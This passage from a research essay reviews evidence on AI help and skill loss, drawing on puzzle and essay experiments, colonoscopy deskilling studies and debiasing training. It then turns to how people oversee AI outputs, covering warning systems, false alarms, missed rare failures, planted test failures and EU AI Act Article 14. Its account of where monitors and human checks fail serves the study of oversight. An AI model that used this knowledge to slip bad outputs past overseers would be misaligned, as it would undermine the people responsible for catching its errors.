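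*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) raises a further doubt about hints. In its experiment, 132 people solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in the right order. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without the option of using AI, then alone again. For a small deduction of points, the AI revealed the correct positions of either one object or three.

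People who had asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles did worse afterwards than people with similar starting scores who had not used the AI. They placed 4.2 of the six objects correctly, compared with 5.0, and took 116 seconds per puzzle instead of 78. Lighter users did about as well as the people they were matched with. As in the fractions experiment, the heavy users may have been slower learners who needed more help.

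Wu and colleagues assigned the amount of information at random, so that comparison is more reliable. People whose AI revealed three positions did better than the control group while they had it and no worse afterwards. Those whose AI revealed only one position did no better while they had it and somewhat worse afterwards, though the latter difference was borderline. Giving people less of the answer therefore does not guarantee that they learn more. A single position is a small part of the solution and comes with no explanation of how to find the rest.

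AI help can also leave people knowing more. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Randomly chosen students could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead on a new test and wrote clearer and more relevant essays, again without AI.

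Students in the AI group broke the rules more often during the first test, which the researchers estimate could explain at most about a third of the immediate gain. After a week, the test-score gain was 0.29 standard deviations for students who had asked the AI to explain concepts and 0.19 for those who had it write for them. These estimates are too imprecise to establish that the first group retained more, and here too the students chose how to use the AI.

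These results probably differ from those of Liu and colleagues because the AI did a different job. In the fractions experiment, the AI could carry out the procedure that people were supposed to practice. The undergraduates had to absorb information, knew they would be tested, and could win money for correct answers. Those with AI spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching.

Contractor and Reyes also compared their result with 13 other randomized experiments. The average effect on learning was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, but some experiments found losses, often where the AI could do the practice for the learner. In one of these, high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a later exam without it.

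None of these experiments taught people to take the outside view, but their results suggest that whether people learn to do so might depend on what the AI gives them. A forecaster practices by choosing a reference class, looking up the base rate and deciding how far to adjust it. If an AI gives her a finished probability, she does none of these steps herself. If it shows her a list of similar past cases and leaves the estimate to her, she gets information she lacked and still practices making the judgment.

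### Doctors who lose an AI assistant

Most of the evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of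 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If the tool caused this fall, it did so within months, in doctors with an average of 28 years of experience who still regularly worked without it. One possible explanation is that doctors search less actively when they expect the tool to draw a box around anything suspicious. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes traveled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on.

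But the study only compares two periods, and other things changed between them. The later patients were somewhat younger, and more of them were men. Age and sex both affect how many adenomas there are to find. The researchers adjusted for them and still found a decline, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. She also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect detection. The study had no comparison center that went without AI over the same months, so a seasonal change or a heavier workload could also have caused the decline. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, and these are the adenomas that matter most for preventing cancer. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

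A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
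|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with at most 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the tool. Some of the gain seemed to remain after the tool was removed, but this remaining gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage.

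Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains why the two studies differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. Deskilling might then be a habit that fades once the tool is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to depend on the tool, since it did not help them. The studies also used different measures. The Polish rate counts adenomas of any size, so it could fall because doctors missed small ones that the Norwegian measure leaves out.

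The Norwegian trial also compares doctors with their own earlier performance, which can hide deskilling in people who are still learning. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example got 65 diagnoses right in her first month and would have reached 70 by month six if she had never used the tool. If she gets 66 after losing it, she appears to have improved slightly, even though using the tool left her with 4 fewer correct diagnoses. For the less experienced Norwegian doctors, the last phase came on average about 17 months after the first. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations after losing the tool, too few to say much about them individually.

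The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates when working without AI held steady after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may have improved for other reasons over such a long period.

If deskilling does occur, it could also distort the evidence that these tools work. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have found a benefit partly because doctors accustomed to AI had become worse at working without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to judge without checking whether the doctors in each trial's unassisted group had used AI before.

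### Training people directly

An institution that wants its staff to judge well without an aid can also train them. Some short courses have had lasting effects, although Kahneman and Tversky's comparison of mistaken intuitions with visual illusions suggests that such training should be difficult.

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had people either play a computer game or watch a video about common biases. One was representativeness, judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Kahneman and Tversky had used it to explain base-rate neglect. The game let players make biased judgments, gave them personal feedback and had them practice. It reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by about 19% both times.

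These participants took tests of the same biases they had just learned about, and such tests may remind people of the lesson. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) avoided this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They gave 290 graduate students a game that trains people against confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes. Students played it either before or after working on a business case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The case did not mention bias or the training. Those who played first were less likely to choose the worse option, which confirmed the hypothesis suggested by the case.

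This is good evidence that training can transfer to a new problem without a reminder. It is less certain that outside-view training would transfer in the same way, because confirmation bias is a different error from base-rate neglect. Course timing also determined which students trained first, so the comparison was not fully random.

The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence, trained people to take the outside view themselves. Its course took less than an hour and taught forecasters, among other things, to look for comparison classes (another name for reference classes). Over four years of tournaments, trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Developing Expert Political Judgment*). That would improve a score of 0.20 to about 0.18 or 0.19.

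The gain is modest, but it appeared on real questions that people answered over months, long after the lesson. The course also taught other techniques, such as averaging several estimates, so we can't tell from the tournaments how much of the improvement came from comparison classes. Schoenegger's AI assistants reduced forecasting errors by about a quarter. That may be a larger effect, but the experiment used different questions and a different measure of error. It also did not test how well people forecast after the assistant was removed.

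A statistical tool can sometimes serve as training, as it may have for the trainee doctors who used coronary care less after a conference about a chest pain tool. People who only read a tool's output have less chance to learn from it, because a score such as 22% does not show which facts produced it.

### Keeping the aid

An institution doesn't need an aid to build lasting skill if its staff keep using it, but many people stop. Some of the Norwegian doctors found the tool's sound alerts disturbing, and doctors had to switch the tool on for each examination. Zhou's hospital in California gave up a colonoscopy tool after a three-month trial in which doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with it and 41.8% without it. Abandoning an aid that doesn't help is sensible, but users may also abandon a good one because it interrupts them or they overrate their own judgment.

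Deskilling is a reason to reject an aid only if people will often have to work without it. The doctor in the earlier example gets 76 diagnoses right with the tool, 66 when it is missing and 70 if she has never used it. If it is missing for one patient in ten, she gets 0.9 × 76 + 0.1 × 66 = 75 right on average, which is still better than 70. She would be better off never having used the tool only if it were missing for more than 60% of her patients.

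This assumes that a mistake does the same harm whether or not the tool is working. If the tool tends to fail in emergencies, when mistakes do more harm, the hospital should accept fewer failures or have its doctors practice without it.

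## What the evidence means for people who oversee AI systems

An overseer decides whether to accept work that an AI system has done, whereas a doctor using a diagnostic tool still makes the diagnosis herself. The overseer may have to approve a decision on a benefits claim, a piece of code, or an email that an AI agent is about to send. Often she can also see another AI's assessment, such as a warning that the code looks unsafe.

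Accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one can be disastrous. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile's automated identification system contributed to three deaths. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system of the warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian plane as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

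### An overseer's outside view

An overseer's outside view is the system's past error rate on similar tasks or, more specifically, a calibrated probability that this output is wrong. Her inside view comes from reading the output and any explanation the AI gives for it.

An overseer's own experience is a poor substitute for a measured error rate, because serious failures are usually rare. If 1 output in 200 is bad, an overseer who carefully checks 100 of them has a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong. Even 300 good outputs in a row could come from a system that fails 1 time in 100.

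An organization's records can also mislead an overseer. If she approves a bad output and nobody notices, the organization records it as a success. This resembles the selective labels problem in the courts, but the organization can largely solve it by thoroughly checking a random sample of outputs, including approved ones. The sample has to be large. Finding five bad outputs in a sample of 1,000, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The developer may also replace the model before the check is complete, in which case the measured rate would describe the old model.

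The choice of reference class also matters here. A coding agent may almost never fail on small edits but fail quite often when it migrates a database. A single error rate for all its work would make the overseer too suspicious of the edits and too trusting of the migrations.

### When failures are rare

Suppose 1 output in 200 is bad, and a warning system flags 90% of the bad outputs and 5% of the good ones. Out of 20,000 outputs, 100 are bad, and the system flags 90 of them along with 995 of the 19,900 good ones.

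| | Bad outputs | Good outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 995 | 1,085 |
| No warning | 10 | 18,905 | 18,915 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,085 warnings, or about 8%, are correct. An overseer who knows that the system catches 90% of bad outputs might think that a flagged output is 90% likely to be bad, which is the mistake physicians make with mammograms.

She could also make the opposite mistake and ignore the warnings because most of them are false. A warning raises the chance that an output is bad from 0.5% to 8%, which may be enough to justify checking it. If a check always finds the fault, it is worth doing when the harm from a bad output would be more than about 12 times the cost of the check. For an output with no warning, the harm would have to be about 1,900 times the cost.

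Reducing false alarms would make the warnings much more informative. If the system flagged 2.5% of good outputs instead of 5%, about 15% of warnings would be correct. If it instead caught every bad output but still flagged 5% of good ones, only 9% would be.

A second warning system might help, depending on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it has the same accuracy, makes independent errors and flags the same output, the chance that the output is bad rises from 8% to 62%. If the two systems always make the same mistakes, the second warning adds no information, and an overseer who treats them as independent would make the same error as the radiologists who counted one shadow twice.

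Overall accuracy is almost useless for judging whether an overseer is doing her job. In this example, someone who approves every output without reading it is right 99.5% of the time.

### Missed targets and ignored alarms

People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

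Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without it into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Some of this is a sensible use of base rates. When targets are rare, an ambiguous shape is probably harmless, so by Bayes' rule an observer needs stronger evidence before calling it a target. The outside view can therefore lead an overseer to miss more failures but raise fewer false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

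However, telling an overseer the failure rate may not change how she searches. In *The prevalence effect is determined by past experience, not future prospects*, Lau and Huang (2010) report that people responded to how often targets had been appearing rather than to what they knew about how often targets would appear.

A more promising remedy is to change what overseers experience. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, and an organization could similarly plant known bad outputs among the real ones. This would make failures less rare and let the organization measure how many the overseer catches. She would probably also raise more false alarms. The size of the benefit is uncertain because reading code or a legal decision is quite different from searching an image.

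Warnings have a similar effect to planted failures because they concentrate the bad outputs. In the example, an overseer who checks only flagged outputs faces a failure rate of 8% instead of 0.5%. This helps only if she keeps taking the warnings seriously.

Medicine provides most of the evidence that people stop checking warnings, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that 112 primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. A high override rate can be reasonable, since the overseer in the example should dismiss 92% of warnings, but the danger is that she will dismiss them without checking.

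False alarms do less harm when people can reject them quickly. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) describes an experiment in which 78 professional annotators marked faces in videos for blurring. One group worked alone, one had a "restrained" AI that made few false suggestions, and one had a "zealous" AI that missed few faces. Annotators with the zealous AI worked faster and found more faces. They could dismiss a wrongly marked face in a moment, whereas someone checking a false warning about a security flaw could need an hour.

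### Experiments on checking an AI's work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the overseer's task directly with 2,784 online workers. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with an answer supposedly extracted by an AI, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers had written the answers themselves, and they scored only the last seven tables, where four of the answers were wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment.

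Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, which made them more reluctant to object. As one would expect if people avoid extra work, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. They were no less accurate overall, at 68% compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

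Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, although participants did not learn which they were. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Lack of knowledge seemed to be a bigger obstacle than lack of effort, so being more alert won't help overseers find mistakes they lack the expertise to recognize.

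People with a more negative view of AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. That isn't enough reason for organizations to hire skeptics, because researchers had measured attitudes for fewer than half of the participants, and skepticism is more useful when most suggestions are wrong. Suppose a skeptic catches 70% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 25% of good ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 20%. If four in seven outputs are bad, the skeptic is right 72% of the time and the enthusiast 69%. If 1 in 200 is bad, the skeptic is right 75% of the time and the enthusiast 80%. Even then, the skeptic is the better choice if accepting a bad output is harmful enough compared with rejecting a good one.

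Two military experiments tested how people respond to information about a system's reliability. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After answering, participants usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They read that the advisor had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

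People changed their answers about 2 percentage points more often when the AI had supposedly undergone extensive testing. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the middle group's higher rate as automation bias among people who know a little about AI. But these figures measure how often people changed their answers, not how often they made mistakes, so we can't tell from them which group relied on the AI most sensibly.

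Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI was wrong on the easier images, cadets switched to the wrong identification in an estimated 8% of their answers, compared with 18% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the advisor was described as extensively tested (8.5% versus 4.6%), while the description made little difference to the public.

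Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they were right 77% of the time, while the public was right 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer her own answer to an AI's. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice images are a rough measure of skill. The two surveys also took place three years apart.

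The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, so it is weak evidence of algorithm aversion. The cadets' response to the testing label is more interesting, but it could not have made them more accurate. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct, so the "extensively tested" advisor was no more accurate than the other one.

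A calibrated probability may be more useful for assigning work than for persuading an overseer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people check the facts in AI outputs, and an AI rated the same outputs. Using the AI's confidence to decide how to combine the two ratings gave better results than relying on either alone. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing them only the search results and evidence the AI had found worked better. The overseer then doesn't see the AI's outside view, but she does get evidence she can check.

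### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in education, asylum cases or criminal proceedings. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

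In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it requires awareness of the bias but does not require reducing it. Awareness is probably not enough, because the physicians in Pakistan who followed errors planted in a chatbot's output had just completed a course on evaluating AI critically. The provision does not mention the opposite mistake, rejecting correct output.

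The duty to enable awareness of automation bias also falls on the provider, the company that develops the system. Many causes of the bias, such as workload, depend on the organization that uses the system. It must assign competent people to oversight, but a separate provision on training is weak. As amended in 2026, that provision requires organizations to support their staff's knowledge of AI but not to guarantee any particular level of it, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

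Enforcement will be difficult because a regulator often can't tell whether an overseer relied on a system too much. Someone who approves 99% of outputs may be careless, or the outputs may be very good. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards accompanying the act to refer to current research on how people use AI. Planting failures among the outputs would give regulators a more direct measure of over-reliance, because they could see how many the overseer catches.

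Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in policing and border control. If each person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 9% of them. But two people who see the same blurred photograph and the same AI suggestion will probably make many of the same mistakes.

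None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Under the 2026 amendment, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

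### Can people do what oversight policies ask?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, people generally can't perform the oversight that the policies expect of them. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty algorithms seem safe and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results.

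Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the plan before the agency could adopt it.

Time is another obstacle. A 2025 notice from the Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, quotes him as saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. In the earlier example, spending ten minutes on each of the 1,085 warnings would take about 180 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work, and would find at most 90 bad outputs.

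Much of Green's evidence concerns courts, policing and child welfare, and not all of it supports him. He acknowledges that child-abuse hotline workers in Allegheny County often overrode wrong scores. The judge in Dane County also seems to have done better than the algorithm, at least if needless cash bail does enough harm. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) are more hopeful. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, they examine cases from Tesla, aviation and air defense and conclude that training, design and better procedures can reduce automation bias.

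These examples suggest that people can oversee algorithms in some settings, but they do little to weaken Green's proposal. Because oversight fails in other settings, an agency needs evidence about its own. Meanwhile, Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States.

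Human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. A named official can hear an appeal, explain a decision and take responsibility for it. These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they don't justify treating that person as a safeguard against the system's mistakes.

### Lessons from medicine and the courts

Some advice for overseers has to be extrapolated from studies of people in different jobs. Radiologists did poorly at combining their own judgment with the AI's, which suggests keeping an overseer's judgment separate from the AI's. Jain and colleagues' results suggest the same for fact-checking. But unlike a radiologist, who can read an X-ray alone, an overseer may need AI help to judge thousands of lines of code.

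The evidence from the hotline workers suggests that overseers will be most useful when they have information the system lacks. For instance, an overseer who knows that a customer has canceled an order can stop an AI agent from shipping it. If she has only the same documents as the AI and is less skilled at reading them, her overrides will probably resemble those of the weaker bail judges.

Fear of blame can make judges too strict, but it may make overseers of AI systems too lenient, because colleagues notice immediately when an overseer delays work by stopping an AI agent, while a flaw she approves may stay hidden for months. Kentucky's experience suggests that a rule could reduce this leniency by taking the blame for delays off the overseer. For example, a company could require a second review of any output whose calibrated chance of being wrong exceeds 5%.
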